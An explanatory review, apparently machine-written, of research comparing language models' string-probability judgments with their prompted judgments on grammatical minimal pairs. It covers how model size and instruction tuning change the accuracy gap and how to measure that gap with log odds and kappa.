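# How model size and instruction tuning change the gap between prompted and probability-based judgments in language models

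## Two ways to get a judgment from a model, and how to measure the gap

A language model is a program that takes a text and computes, for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. A chatbot writes by repeating this computation token after token. Researchers can use the same computation in two ways to find out how a model rates a text. They can feed in the text and multiply the probabilities the model gives to its tokens. When they compare two sentences this way, they count the one with the higher product as the model's choice. Or they can put the text into a question, such as "Is this a good sentence of English?", and look at the answer.

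The two methods often give different results, even on the same network. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared them on grammar and word meaning and found that the probabilities of the text itself were nearly always at least as accurate as the answers to prompts. But Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, found that prompting works much better than probabilities for some newer, larger open models.

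The question matters outside linguistics because developers now use language models as overseers, which judge, score or monitor the output of other models, usually by answering questions. If an overseer's answers are less accurate than its probabilities, it is a worse judge than it could be. The accuracy gap measures this difference as accuracy by string probability (the probability of the text) minus accuracy by prompted judgment (the answer to a question about the text).

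### String probability and minimal pairs

Take the opening "The keys to the cabinet", an example from Hu and Levy. The model's output at that point is a list of numbers that sum to one, with (one hopes) a larger number beside "are" than beside "is". To score a whole sentence, researchers take the probability of each token given all the tokens before it, and multiply. The products shrink fast: ten tokens at 0.1 apiece give one in ten billion. In practice everyone therefore works with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

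$$\log P(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

Here $s$ is the sentence and $t_1, \dots, t_n$ are its tokens. Many papers call this the direct measure.

A string's probability alone is a poor guide to whether it is grammatical. In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) explain this with a simple model in which a writer has a message and then puts it into words, with or without an error. The string's probability therefore depends on both the message and the wording. "He went to the store" is more probable than "Cordelia went to the store", though both are grammatical. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, even gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", presumably because people rarely write about several moons.

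The remedy is the minimal pair: two sentences that differ only in the feature under test, one acceptable and one not. In the formal version, the bad sentence is one error away from the good one and most likely a botched attempt at the same message $m$. If errors have a small probability $\varepsilon$, then approximately

$$\log P(s_{\text{good}}) \approx \log P(m), \qquad \log P(s_{\text{bad}}) \approx \log P(m) + \log \varepsilon + \text{constant}$$

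and the message drops out when one subtracts. What remains is the cost of the error. Hu and colleagues checked the consequence on GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B, a much larger model from Meta. When they pooled grammatical and ungrammatical sentences without regard to pairs, a randomly drawn good sentence outscored a randomly drawn bad one at most 75% of the time, whichever of five scoring formulas they used. On the pairs, the same models were right about 80% of the time.

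Rare words are a harder test of whether effects on probability cancel out within a minimal pair. *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) rebuilds BLiMP, a standard English collection of 67 kinds of minimal pair, with words of different frequency. Every base model assigned far lower probabilities to sentences with rare words. Accuracy on the pairs fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points between the most common and the rarest vocabulary, because rare words lowered the probability of both sentences in a pair.

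Each extra token multiplies a string's probability by a factor below one, so a correct form that takes more tokens starts at a disadvantage. Some researchers therefore divide the summed log probability by the number of tokens. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych, 2026) reports both versions for 19 models. For the vocative, the form a Ukrainian name takes when one addresses its bearer, accuracy was 15.3% with the plain sum and 32.3% with the average per token. For calques, word-for-word borrowings from Russian, averaging lowered accuracy from 77.3% to 64.9%. An accuracy gap of five or ten points between prompted and direct judgments can thus depend on how the direct measure handles length, which has nothing to do with prompting.

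### Base models and tuned models

A base model is trained only to predict text. Developers then usually add instruction tuning, which is further training on examples of instructions followed by good responses. Preference training comes next and raises the probability of responses that human raters prefer, or that a reward model standing in for them scores highly. The two best-known methods of preference training are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimisation (DPO). A later section covers their mathematics.

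Both kinds of tuning change the weights that produce string probabilities, so a tuned model has a different distribution over strings from its base model. A tuned model's string probability also depends on where the sentence appears in a conversation. Pasternak, who tested only tuned models, put each sentence in the assistant's turn, after a system message and any background the item needed. His direct scores therefore measure how likely the assistant is to reply with that sentence. His items depended on which word was stressed, which he marked with capitals, bold type and similar formatting. For example, "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" and "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" answer different questions. Assistants rarely add such emphasis unless asked, and Pasternak suspects that this distorted the direct scores. When the model is prompted for a judgment, the emphasis is part of the input,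 so its low probability as output doesn't affect the result.

### Three readings

"Prompting" covers two different readings, which makes three in all.

| Reading | What the model receives | What the researcher records |
|---|---|---|
| String probability | "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied", each on its own | The log probability of each sentence |
| Verdict probability | A question about one or both sentences | The probabilities of answer tokens such as "Yes" and "No", or "1" and "2" |
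| Written verdict | The same question | The answer the model generates as text, with or without reasoning before it |

Many studies that compare prompting with probability-based judgments use probabilities for both. Hu and Levy compute their prompted scores from the probabilities of answer tokens, as do Pasternak; White and Arase; and Babarytskyi and colleagues. Their other method uses the probabilities of the tokens in the sentence being judged.

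Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, put the two on a common footing by defining a preference strength for each. For a pair of sentences $S_1$ and $S_2$, the direct preference is

$$\Delta_{\text{direct}} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2)$$

For the prompted preference they ask which sentence is better, once with $S_1$ in first place (prompt $q_1$) and once with $S_1$ in second place (prompt $q_2$), and average:

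$$\Delta_{\text{prompt}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\log \tfrac{P(\text{1}\mid q_1)}{P(\text{2}\mid q_1)} + \log \tfrac{P(\text{2}\mid q_2)}{P(\text{1}\mid q_2)}\Big)$$

The sign gives the choice and the size gives its strength.

Each pair is presented twice, once in each order, because many models lean towards one answer label whatever it stands for. Babarytskyi and colleagues measured order consistency, the share of pairs on which a model picks the same sentence in both orders. Choosing letters at random would give about 50%. Ten of their 19 models stayed below 5%, which means these models chose the same letter in both orders for nearly every pair.

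In Babarytskyi and colleagues' study, the base version of Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, reached 84.6% prompted accuracy, the third-highest figure, with an order consistency of only 19.2%. They conclude that the 84.6% reflects positional preference rather than grammatical knowledge. That seems too strong, because the scoring rule averages the margins from the two orders. If the content of a pair contributes $c$ to the margin for the correct sentence, and position contributes $b$ in one order and $-b$ in the other, the average is $c$. A model with only a positional bias would therefore score about 50%.

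The low consistency does make the model's individual answers unusable. The model was right on every pair it answered consistently (19.2%) and right in exactly one of the two orders on each of the others (80.8%). Taking the likelier letter would therefore have given the correct answer about 60% of the time (19.2% plus half of 80.8%). The probabilities of the two letters contained a good deal of grammatical information that was missing from the individual answers.

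The most probable verdict can also simply differ from the written one. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) gave six tuned models multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU benchmark and compared the likeliest answer letter at the start of the reply with the option the full reply settled on. For the smallest Llama 2 chat model, the two differed on 51.4% of questions, and accuracy was 41.0% by the full reply and 34.9% by the first token. Part of the mismatch came from replies that refused to answer or opened with a phrase such as "Sure", and so did not start with an answer letter. For the largest Llama 2 model, the mismatch was 13.2% and the accuracies were closer, at 55.6% and 53.9%.

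Those models date from 2023, and researchers have since started adding the words "My answer is" before reading the probabilities, as Song and colleagues do. Still, *Look at the Text* (2024) reports that tuned models' written answers are more robust to changes in the question than their first-token probabilities. And if a model writes out its reasoning first, the probability of "Yes" right after the question measures an immediate answer, which users never see.

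Which method a researcher can use often depends on what access the model allows. Measuring string probability requires the probability of every token in a text the researcher chooses, and companies that sell closed models mostly do not provide these probabilities. Hu and Levy mention that OpenAI withdrew arbitrary token probabilities for one of its models two days before a conference accepted their paper. Most of the string probability results below therefore come from open models.

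### The comparison by Hu and Levy

When Hu and Levy wrote, linguists were drawing broad conclusions from chatbots' answers to questions. One group had prompted GPT-3 for grammaticality judgments and concluded that it did not understand even common words. Hu and Levy worried that such a prompt tests both whether the model has learned the regularity and whether it can answer questions about it. They designed four tasks, ordered by how much each differs from next-word prediction.

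| Task | Items | Direct measure | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word prediction | 384 simple factual sentences; 222 openings of news articles from March 2023 | Log probability of the true last word | What word is most likely to come next? |
| Word comparison | 395 pairs, such as "The archer released the arrow / interview" | Which last word is more probable | The same, with the two words offered as options |
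| Sentence judgment | 735 minimal pairs of English grammar | Which sentence is more probable | Is this a good sentence of English? (one sentence at a time) |
| Sentence comparison | The same 735 pairs | The same | Which of these two is the better sentence? |

Hu and Levy included the news articles to check for memorization, since the models had almost certainly not seen them in training. Each question came in three formats. The simple question kept the text close to the model's answer. The instruction format began with "You are a helpful writing assistant" and then gave a command. The complex question introduced the text first and asked about it afterwards, which put the most words between the text and the answer. When a prompt offered two options, Hu and Levy tested both orders and averaged the results.

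Hu and Levy tested six models. Three were Flan-T5 models from Google, with 80 million, 780 million and 3 billion parameters, all tuned on a large collection of instructions. The other three came from OpenAI: text-curie-001, at its core a plain GPT-3 language model; text-davinci-002, which also had supervised tuning; and text-davinci-003, which had both supervised tuning and reinforcement learning. The Flan-T5 models were trained to fill gaps in text, so they have no left-to-right sentence probability in the ordinary sense. Hu and Levy instead masked each word in turn and added up the log probabilities of the true words.

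Across the four tasks the direct measure nearly always did best, but Hu and Levy list a few exceptions. In word prediction, the smallest Flan-T5 did best with the instruction format. The complex question worked relatively well for the largest, Flan-T5-XL, in word prediction and for the two davinci models in word comparison. The clearest reversal came from a small trial of text-davinci-003 in Mandarin Chinese, where the direct measure was right 60% of the time in sentence comparison and the prompts about 80%. Hu and Levy guess that a model built mainly for English does badly on a Chinese sentence without context, and that the Chinese wording of the prompt provided some. Six models are too few to tell whether the davinci results are the start of a trend, and one of the exceptions is the smallest model tested.

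The two measures also diverged on individual items. Hu and Levy correlated the preference strengths from the direct measure with those from each prompt. The correlation was highest for word prediction with the simple question, and it generally fell as the task became less like next-word prediction and the format less like simply presenting the text. This pattern fits better with a task demand imposed by the question, meaning a difficulty that comes from the form of a test and not from the ability it is meant to measure. Poor grammar alone would not produce the pattern.

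The sentence judgment task held the prompts to a stricter standard than the direct measure. The direct measure only had to rank the good sentence above the bad one, while the prompts had to make "Yes" more probable than "No" for the good sentence and "No" more probable than "Yes" for the bad one. A model that gives "Yes" a probability of 0.95 for good sentences and 0.90 for bad ones would score 50% by Hu and Levy's rule, which is chance level. It would score 100% by White and Arase's rule, which only requires "Yes" to be more probable for the good sentence than for the bad one. Some of the gap in this task may therefore come from a bias towards "Yes". Sentence comparison does not have this problem, and the prompts did better there for every model that was above chance, though they generally still fell short of the direct measure.

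The linguist Roni Katzir had argued that a language model's behaviour is its competence, since extra time or resources cannot help it recover from an error as they help a person. Hu and Levy think the distinction between competence and performance can apply to models, with string probabilities reflecting competence and responses to prompts reflecting performance. They point out that worked examples in the prompt, or room to reason before answering, do correct some errors. They conclude that a wrong answer to a question about grammar is weak evidence that the model has not learned the rule, and one can accept this without adopting their terms.

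Hu and Levy acknowledge that they used only three question formats, gave no worked examples in any prompt, and tested a small class of models. They tested no chat models because OpenAI did not release token probabilities for those. Their study shows that the gap existed in the models of 2022, but it cannot separate the effect of size from that of training, since the OpenAI models differ in training and the Flan-T5 models all had the same tuning.

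### Measuring the gap

The obvious measure of the gap is the difference in accuracy, in percentage points. This is how many more mistakes per hundred items result from prompting the model instead of using its probabilities. The measure becomes misleading when both accuracies are near 100%, because the difference between them must shrink as they approach that limit.

Log odds avoid that. The odds of an accuracy $a$ are $a/(1-a)$, the number of right answers per wrong one, and the gap in log odds is

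$$g = \ln\frac{a_{\text{direct}}}{1-a_{\text{direct}}} - \ln\frac{a_{\text{prompt}}}{1-a_{\text{prompt}}}$$

In an invented example, a small model is right 80% of the time by string probability and 60% by prompting, a gap of 20 percentage points. A large model is right 96% of the time by string probability and 90% by prompting, a gap of 6 points.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy by string probability | 80% | 96% |
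| Accuracy by prompting | 60% | 90% |
| Gap in percentage points | 20 | 6 |
| Gap in log odds | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Prompted errors per direct error | 2.0 | 2.5 |

In points, the gap has shrunk by more than two thirds. In log odds, it hasn't changed, because the odds rose from 4 and 1.5 to 24 and 9, which keeps their ratio the same. In errors, prompting has fallen further behind, from 2 times as many as the direct measure to 2.5 times as many. All three measures are valid. Points are useful for estimating how many bad judgments an overseer will pass. Readers who want to know whether scale helps prompting more than it helps the direct measure should also look at log odds. Much of the statistics in this field already uses that scale, since both Song and colleagues and Pasternak test their comparisons with logistic regression.

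Accuracy alone doesn't show whether the two methods succeed on the same items. Babarytskyi and colleagues give the raw counts for one tuned model, Gemma 3 4B. Only the probability method was right on 10.4% of pairs, and only the prompt was right on 6.9%. The accuracy gap is therefore 3.5 points, even though the two methods disagreed on 17.3% of pairs.

One of the two measures researchers use for agreement is the correlation across items between $\Delta_{\text{direct}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{prompt}}$, which uses the strength of each preference as well as its direction. However, the correlation doesn't change when all the preferences from one method shift by the same amount. For example, if one method gives preferences for the good sentence of 1, 2 and 3 on three items and the other gives −1.5, −0.5 and 0.5, the correlation is perfect, even though the first method gets all three items right and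 the second gets only one.

The other measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects the raw rate of agreement for the agreement one would expect by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_{\text{obs}} - p_{\text{exp}}}{1 - p_{\text{exp}}}$$

Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, describe the version of kappa that suits this purpose. It is calculated from whether each answer is right or wrong, and it equals 1 when both readings fail on exactly the same items and 0 when their errors are independent.

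In the second invented example, two methods are each right on 90% of 1,000 items, and their errors are independent. Both are right on 810 items and both are wrong on 10, so they agree on 820. The accuracy gap is zero and the agreement rate is 82%. Two unrelated methods with these accuracies would also agree on 82% of items by chance, so kappa is zero. Despite the high agreement, knowing which items one method gets wrong doesn't help predict which items the other gets wrong.

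Kappa depends on how the judgments are coded. Computing it on the answers themselves ("A" or "B", each correct half the time) lowers chance agreement to 50% and raises kappa to 0.64 on the same data. Both values are correct, but the higher one mostly reflects the high accuracy of both methods.

Klein and colleagues interpret kappa as the share of items on which one classifier copies another's response, assuming the two are equally accurate and answer independently on the remaining items. Song and colleagues found a kappa of about 0.25 between direct and prompted answers in models that were mostly accurate by both methods. If the two methods were equally accurate, that would correspond to copying on a quarter of the items.

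Kappa is noisy. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, its confidence interval still spans about 0.2 with 400 items. Differences in accuracy also limit how high kappa can be. A little algebra shows that the highest kappa two methods can reach is $2/(1+e^{g})$, where $g$ is the size of the gap between their accuracies in log odds. For both models in the table above, that ceiling is 0.55. *Beyond accuracy* (2020), which introduced kappa on right and wrong answers, notes that kappa corrects for accuracy but is not independent of it.

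### How a gap can close

Write $D$ for accuracy by string probability, $P$ for accuracy by prompting and $G$ for the gap. Since $G = D - P$, any change in the model changes the gap by

$$\Delta G = \Delta D - \Delta P$$

This is just subtraction, and it holds in both percentage points and log odds. It distinguishes a gap that narrows because the prompted answers get better from one that narrows because the probability-based judgments get worse. The gap can also stay the same while both scores rise or fall by the same amount.

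Instruction tuning can narrow the gap by raising prompted accuracy or by lowering accuracy by string probability. Both happened in the Ukrainian data of Babarytskyi and colleagues, in two open models of about a billion parameters each. In Gemma 3 1B, the gap fell from 24.2 points in the base version to 3.9 in the instruction-tuned version. Nearly all of that change came from prompted accuracy, which rose from 47.5% to 65.9%, while accuracy by string probability slipped from 71.7% to 69.8%. In Llama 3.2 1B, the gap fell from 15.6 points to 5.2 because accuracy by string probability dropped from 68.4% to 57.8%. Its prompted accuracy stayed close to chance, at 52.8% before tuning and 52.6% after.

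## What larger models change

Larger models narrow the accuracy gap mainly because their prompted answers are more accurate. String probabilities already separate good sentences from bad ones fairly well in models with one or two billion parameters, and they improve little as models grow further. In some recent models the gap is negative, meaning prompting is more accurate than comparing string probabilities.

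### The task-demand explanation

Infants of six to nine months look towards an object when someone names it, well before they can say its name, so a test that required them to speak would miss what they know. Developmental psychologists call such a requirement a "task demand". In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) proposed that prompts similarly hide what language models know.

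A language model's basic training teaches it to assign probabilities to text, so measuring a string's probability adds no further task. To answer a question about a sentence, the model must also interpret the question, find the relevant information and map the result to an answer such as "1" or "2". A failure at any of these steps can produce a wrong answer even when the model's string probabilities are right. Hu and Frank predicted that small models would fail at these steps more often than large ones. The alternative was that a weak model would do equally badly by every method.

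The strictest version of this explanation makes a quantitative prediction. Suppose a model gets through all the steps with probability $r$ and then gives the answer its string probabilities favour. Otherwise it guesses between two options. With $D$ and $P$ again for direct and prompted accuracy,

$$P = rD + \frac{1-r}{2}, \qquad G = D - P = (1-r)\left(D - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

As $r$ rises towards 1, the gap $G$ shrinks towards zero. It never becomes negative, because here the prompted answer is just a noisy copy of the direct one. Hu and Frank call their notion of task demands informal and don't commit to anything this strict, but the strict version is a useful baseline for the results below.

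### Base models up to 70 billion parameters

Hu and Frank tested 13 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters: five from the Pythia family, three from Llama 2, two each from OLMo and Gemma, and one from Mistral. For word prediction, they used LAMBADA, a set of short passages whose last word depends on the whole passage. They compared the log probability of that word after the passage alone with its log probability after a question about which word comes next. For grammar, they used 650 pairs from BLiMP and a second, smaller source of minimal pairs. The prompt showed both sentences and asked which was more grammatically correct.

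The direct measure generally did better on both tasks, but its advantage shrank as models got larger. Hu and Frank tested whether prompted scores rise faster with size than direct scores do (an interaction between size and method). The interaction was significant for word prediction (t = 7.654, p = 0.005) and borderline for grammar (z = 1.995, p = 0.046). Only one of the 13 models, Llama 2 70B, has more than 13 billion parameters, so the upper end of the trend depends heavily on that model.

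On grammar, the Pythia and OLMo families showed no trend, and their prompted accuracy stayed close to chance at every size. Hu and Frank speculate that Pythia behaved differently because its developers used about a tenth as much training data as others did. That can't explain OLMo's results, since its two models were trained on 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens, more than Llama 2's 2 trillion.

The scoring rule may explain part of it. Hu and Frank presented each pair in both orders and scored each order separately instead of averaging the two margins. A strong bias towards one answer label therefore pulls accuracy towards 50%, even when the verdict probabilities contain considerable grammatical information, as they did in the base version of Gemma 3 12B. Some of the narrowing in other families could come from a weaker label bias. That would still count as handling a task demand better, because the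 task requires mapping a judgment to the right label.

None of the 13 models was instruction-tuned, so instruction tuning can't explain the narrowing gap in this study. Hu and Frank also held size constant by testing ten training checkpoints of OLMo 7B. In word prediction, the direct score soon levelled off while the prompted score kept rising (t = 24.41, p < 0.0001), so more training narrowed the gap, as more parameters had. They didn't repeat this test for grammar because even the fully trained model did badly when prompted.

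The same paper also compares free production with forced choice, a comparison easily confused with the one above. In one task, models completed a pattern of digits, either by writing the answer or by giving the correct option a higher probability than the alternatives. They did better with forced choice, by a margin that shrank with model size (z = 2.631, p = 0.009). The other task used trick questions, such as finding the price of a coat when a chair costs $10 more and the two together cost $13. The interaction between method and model size was not significant in this task, and the larger models strongly preferred the intuitive wrong answer. Both methods measure the model's response to a problem, so the comparison has no direct bearing on the accuracy gap.

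### The reversal in larger models

Song and colleagues extended the range to 405 billion parameters. They tested 21 open models from the Qwen 2.5, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Mistral families on 1,048 minimal pairs, 670 of them from BLiMP and the rest from examples in the journal *Linguistic Inquiry*. They used eight prompts, five that presented both sentences for a choice and three that presented one sentence at a time. Prompting was more accurate than string probability in models with at least 70 billion parameters and less accurate in smaller ones. The interaction between method and log size was 0.22 (p < 0.0001).

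Their regression coefficients also give the two trends separately. With $N$ for the number of parameters in billions, the fitted log odds of a correct answer are

$$\text{direct: } 1.64 + 0.03 \ln N, \qquad \text{prompted: } 1.07 + 0.25 \ln N$$

Converted into accuracies, this gives the following.

| Parameters | String probability | Prompting | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 84.0% | 76.3% | 8 |
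| 7 billion | 84.6% | 82.6% | 2 |
| 70 billion | 85.5% | 89.4% | −4 |
| 405 billion | 86.1% | 92.9% | −7 |

Over the whole range of model sizes, prompted accuracy rises by almost 17 points and accuracy based on string probability by about 2, so nearly all of the change in the gap comes from better answers to prompts. The fitted curves cross at about 14 billion parameters, well below 70 billion. Between 13 and 70 billion, the study includes only the two versions of Qwen 2.5 32B, so 70 billion is better read as the start of a size group than as a measured threshold.

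Song and colleagues found no reversal on word prediction. With real sentences from Wikipedia and the news, the direct measure was more accurate than prompting in small models, and both methods came close to 100% accuracy in large ones.

The strict copying model doesn't fit the grammar results, because at 70 billion parameters it would require $r$, a probability, to be 1.11. Either the larger models have knowledge about the sentences that their string probabilities don't reflect, or string probability is an imperfect measure of what they have learned.

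### Size or tuning

In Song and colleagues' study, five of the eight models with at least 70 billion parameters are instruction-tuned, compared with about four of the 13 smaller models. (The number of smaller models could be 16, depending on how one counts the OLMo 2 variants.) The study includes Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large only in tuned form, while every OLMo 2 model is small and untuned. The regression formula in the appendix has terms for size and method but none for tuning, so it can't separate the effect of size from that of tuning.

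A rough calculation suggests that tuning explains only part of the interaction of 0.22. Across the 21 models, the share of tuned ones rises by about 0.07 for each unit of log size. To produce the whole interaction, tuning would have to improve prompted answers relative to string probabilities by about 3 in log odds, which multiplies the odds by 20. In the Gemma 3 1B pair from the Ukrainian study, the improvement was 0.85, which would account for a bit under a third of the interaction.

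Size probably raises prompted accuracy by itself, which fits Hu and Frank's results with base models. The size at which prompting overtakes string probability is much less certain. With the same assumed effect of 0.85, base models would reach that point at roughly 100 billion parameters and tuned models below 1 billion. It will remain unknown until someone reruns the regression with a term for tuning. The study already has the data for this, since it includes base and tuned versions of Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 at seven sizes.

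### The reversal on sentence stress

All 17 models in Pasternak's October 2026 study are instruction-tuned, so his results can't come from a changing mix of base and tuned models. The models belong to the Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families and range from 0.6 to 35 billion parameters. He wrote 282 minimal pairs in which the context determines where the stress belongs, and marked the stress in the text in eight ways, which gave 2,256 pairs.

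String probability beat chance in every model and beat prompting in the smaller ones. Asking the model to choose between the two sentences was significantly more accurate than string probability in five of the 34 combinations of model and prompt: Gemma 4 31B with both wordings of the question, and Gemma 4 12B, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3.5 27B with one wording each. The margins were wide in the Gemma models, and the best result was 95.3%, from Gemma 4 31B. Questions that showed one sentence and asked for "Yes" or "No" were generally less accurate than this forced choice, especially in the larger models.

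Parameter count only loosely predicts these results. Prompting had no significant advantage in Qwen3 32B, even though that model is slightly larger than Gemma 4 31B. The two mixture-of-experts models, which use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, did worse than smaller ordinary models from the same families, and the difference was largest in prompted accuracy.

Pasternak attributes the reversal to unsolicited stress marks, which he says distort string probabilities. To test this, he replaced the usual marks with random strings of symbols, so that a stressed word looked like "\$:#swam#:\$". Accuracy fell overall, but it fell more for string probability than for forced choice, even after he controlled for their different starting points. Forced choice was now significantly more accurate in 12 combinations instead of five.

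The added reversals in this second experiment come largely from a drop in $D$. Prompting became relatively better because the sentences suited string probability less. Distorted probabilities can't fully explain the reversals, though, because the small models were given the same odd sentences and prompting mostly still did worse in them. A model apparently also has to be good enough at answering the question for prompting to do better than string probability on these sentences.

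### Where the better answers come from

If larger models consulted their own string probabilities more reliably when answering, the two methods should agree on more items as model size increases. Under the strict copying model, the accuracies in the table above imply a kappa of about 0.65 at 1.5 billion parameters and 0.9 at 7 billion. The kappa in Song and colleagues' data is far lower, at about 0.25, so the two methods evidently make most of their errors on different items.

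Song and colleagues also tested whether a model has privileged access to its own probabilities. They correlated the prompted preferences of each model A with the direct preferences of each model B, including the case where A and B are the same model. Any two good models will agree to some extent because both are often right, so evidence of privileged access would be a model's prompted preferences correlating more strongly with its own direct preferences than with those of a nearly identical model. The OLMo 2 family includes such models, trained on the same data in a different order.

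The researchers limited this test to the 294 pairs on which at least 5% of the models disagreed. The correlation between a model's prompted and probability-based judgments never exceeded 0.25, and it was no higher than the correlation with a twin or the base or tuned counterpart. The result also held among models with at least 70 billion parameters, and for simple word prediction, where the prompts are very unlikely to explain it.

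On the full set of sentences, the larger the model that answered the questions, the better its preferences matched the string probabilities of models in general (p = 0.001). The size of the model that supplied the string probabilities made no detectable difference (p = 0.47). Larger models thus seem to give answers closer to the probabilities any competent model would assign, with no special link to their own.

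The task-demand explanation therefore needs to change. Small models may well misread questions and mix up answer labels, but larger models' answers need not be based on their own probability for the sentence. Pasternak suggests that the answers could rest on something like factual knowledge about language, comparable to knowing a recipe. Alternatively, prompting could draw on what a model uses to interpret its input, while string probability draws on what it uses to produce output, much as comprehension and production differ in people. The existing data aren't enough to choose between these possibilities. Song and colleagues acknowledge that theirs is a null result, and that larger closed models might behave differently.

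### Supplying the rule

The task-demand explanation also predicts that help with the question should benefit small models most. In *Explain-then-Process*, Scheinberg, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had a strong model explain a grammatical rule for a beginner, then placed that explanation before the question. They compared three cheaper models (GPT-3.5, Claude Haiku and an open Llama model) with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on difficult minimal pairs in English, Chinese and Russian. In some conditions, the models also reasoned step by step before answering.

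The "difference" in this table is between large and small models, all of them prompted. The researchers did not measure string probability.

| Condition | Small models | Large models | Difference in points | Difference in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 75.0% | 88.0% | 13.0 | 0.89 |
| Reasoning | 76.2% | 90.7% | 14.5 | 1.11 |
| Rule | 84.8% | 95.2% | 10.4 | 1.27 |
| Rule and reasoning | 90.4% | 96.2% | 5.8 | 0.99 |

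Scheinberg and colleagues emphasise that the difference between small and large models fell from 13.0 to 5.8 points. In log odds, though, the difference is slightly larger with the rule and reasoning than with the bare question. The small models made 2.1 times as many errors as the large ones with the bare question, and 2.5 times as many with the rule and reasoning. Both groups improved greatly, and the difference in points shrank partly because the large models had fewer errors left to correct. In English, the rule alone widened the difference from 12.9 to 17.4 points. Help with the question clearly works, but these averages show a larger benefit for small models only in percentage points.

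Another part of the study better supports one of the proposed steps, finding the relevant information. On the English pairs, GPT-4o scored 90.2% when it received the relevant rule. When it received explanations of all the rules and had to pick the right one, it scored only 77.8%, barely above the 75.8% it scored with an irrelevant explanation. GPT-3.5 scored lower but showed the same pattern. Finding the relevant information is therefore an obstacle, and at least one large model had not overcome it.

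Explaining a rule may also teach a model something it didn't know. In one kind of Chinese question, the word *haishi* can't occur with the particle *ma*. GPT-3.5 chose the correct sentence in only 18.7% of pairs testing this restriction, far below chance, but in 100% once it was given an explanation written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It may have learned the restriction but been unable to apply it when asked, or it may never have learned it. String probabilities for the same pairs would help distinguish these possibilities, but GPT-3.5 is a closed model.

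### Whether size harms string probability

Increasing model size could also change the gap by making string probabilities worse, and psycholinguists have found one respect in which it does. A word's surprisal is the negative log of its probability given the preceding words, and people tend to read words with high surprisal more slowly. *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (Oh and Schuler, 2022) compared surprisal from five GPT-Neo models and eight OPT models with two datasets of human reading times. Within each family, larger models always predicted text better and reading times worse, on both datasets. Surprisal from the larger models predicted faster reading of names than was observed, and slower reading of function words such as conjunctions. Oh and Schuler suspected that large models memorise sequences from their training data.

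Later work suggests that the amount of training data matters more than model size. Oh (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, varied the two separately and found that most models of current capacity predicted reading times best after about two billion tokens. Llama 2 was trained on a thousand times as many. *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (2025) rules out the explanation that the test passages had leaked into the training data. *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) reports that the effect also occurs with brain imaging.

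Researchers still disagree about the cause of the decline. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026), a study of Chinese reading, lists several possible causes, including that large models predict rare words better than any human reader could. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) finds that models predict reading times best when their predictions resemble simple statistics over short word sequences. Its review of earlier work describes the decline as not fully understood.

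A worse match with human readers doesn't make string probability less accurate on minimal pairs. A person may pause at an unfamiliar surname that a large model predicts easily, but such effects largely cancel out within a pair. Song and colleagues' direct scores rise slightly with model size, up to 405 billion parameters. The mismatch matters more when there is no paired sentence for comparison, because a larger model's string probability may be a worse estimate than a smaller model's of how odd a single passage would seem to a human reader.

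## What instruction tuning changes when the base model is held fixed

Instruction tuning changes the accuracy gap mostly by improving prompted answers, though it sometimes also makes string probabilities slightly less accurate. The best evidence comes from comparing a base model with its tuned version. In the most striking case, tuning turned a 19-point advantage for string probability into an 11-point advantage for prompting. In two other models of the same size, prompted answers stayed at chance on the same sentences.

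### Comparing a model with its own base version

A base model and its tuned version share their size, architecture and pretraining, so any difference between them must come from what the developer did after pretraining. Testing both versions on the same items by both methods gives four accuracies, enough to compute every term in $\Delta G = \Delta D - \Delta P$. But this comparison doesn't separate the effects of instruction tuning from those of preference training, because most developers release only the model that has had both.

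Using the same prompt for a base model and its tuned version can put one of them at a disadvantage, but adapting the prompt adds a second difference between them. Base models don't reliably follow a bare instruction, so *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) gives them three worked examples before the test question. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) uses the same sentence-completion format for base and tuned models, which may work against the tuned ones because they have learned to answer questions. The researchers therefore ran a follow-up that gave 21 tuned models the same passages as questions, using each model's own chat format.

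### Plausibility judgments at 7 billion parameters

*Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* (Kauf, Lenci and colleagues, 2024) compared the base and tuned versions of three open 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral, Falcon and MPT. It used three sets of sentences to test whether the models could tell plausible events from implausible ones.

| Set | Plausible | Implausible | Human accuracy |
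|---|---|---|---|
| Person and thing | The teacher bought the laptop | The laptop bought the teacher | 100% |
| Two people | The nanny tutored the boy | The boy tutored the nanny | 95% |
| Unusual object | The actor won the award | The actor won the battle | 99% |

The first two sets also include a passive version of every sentence. Kauf and colleagues report a total of about 2,000 pairs, but their item counts (391 for the first two sets together and 395 for the third) give 1,177 pairs, or 2,354 sentences.

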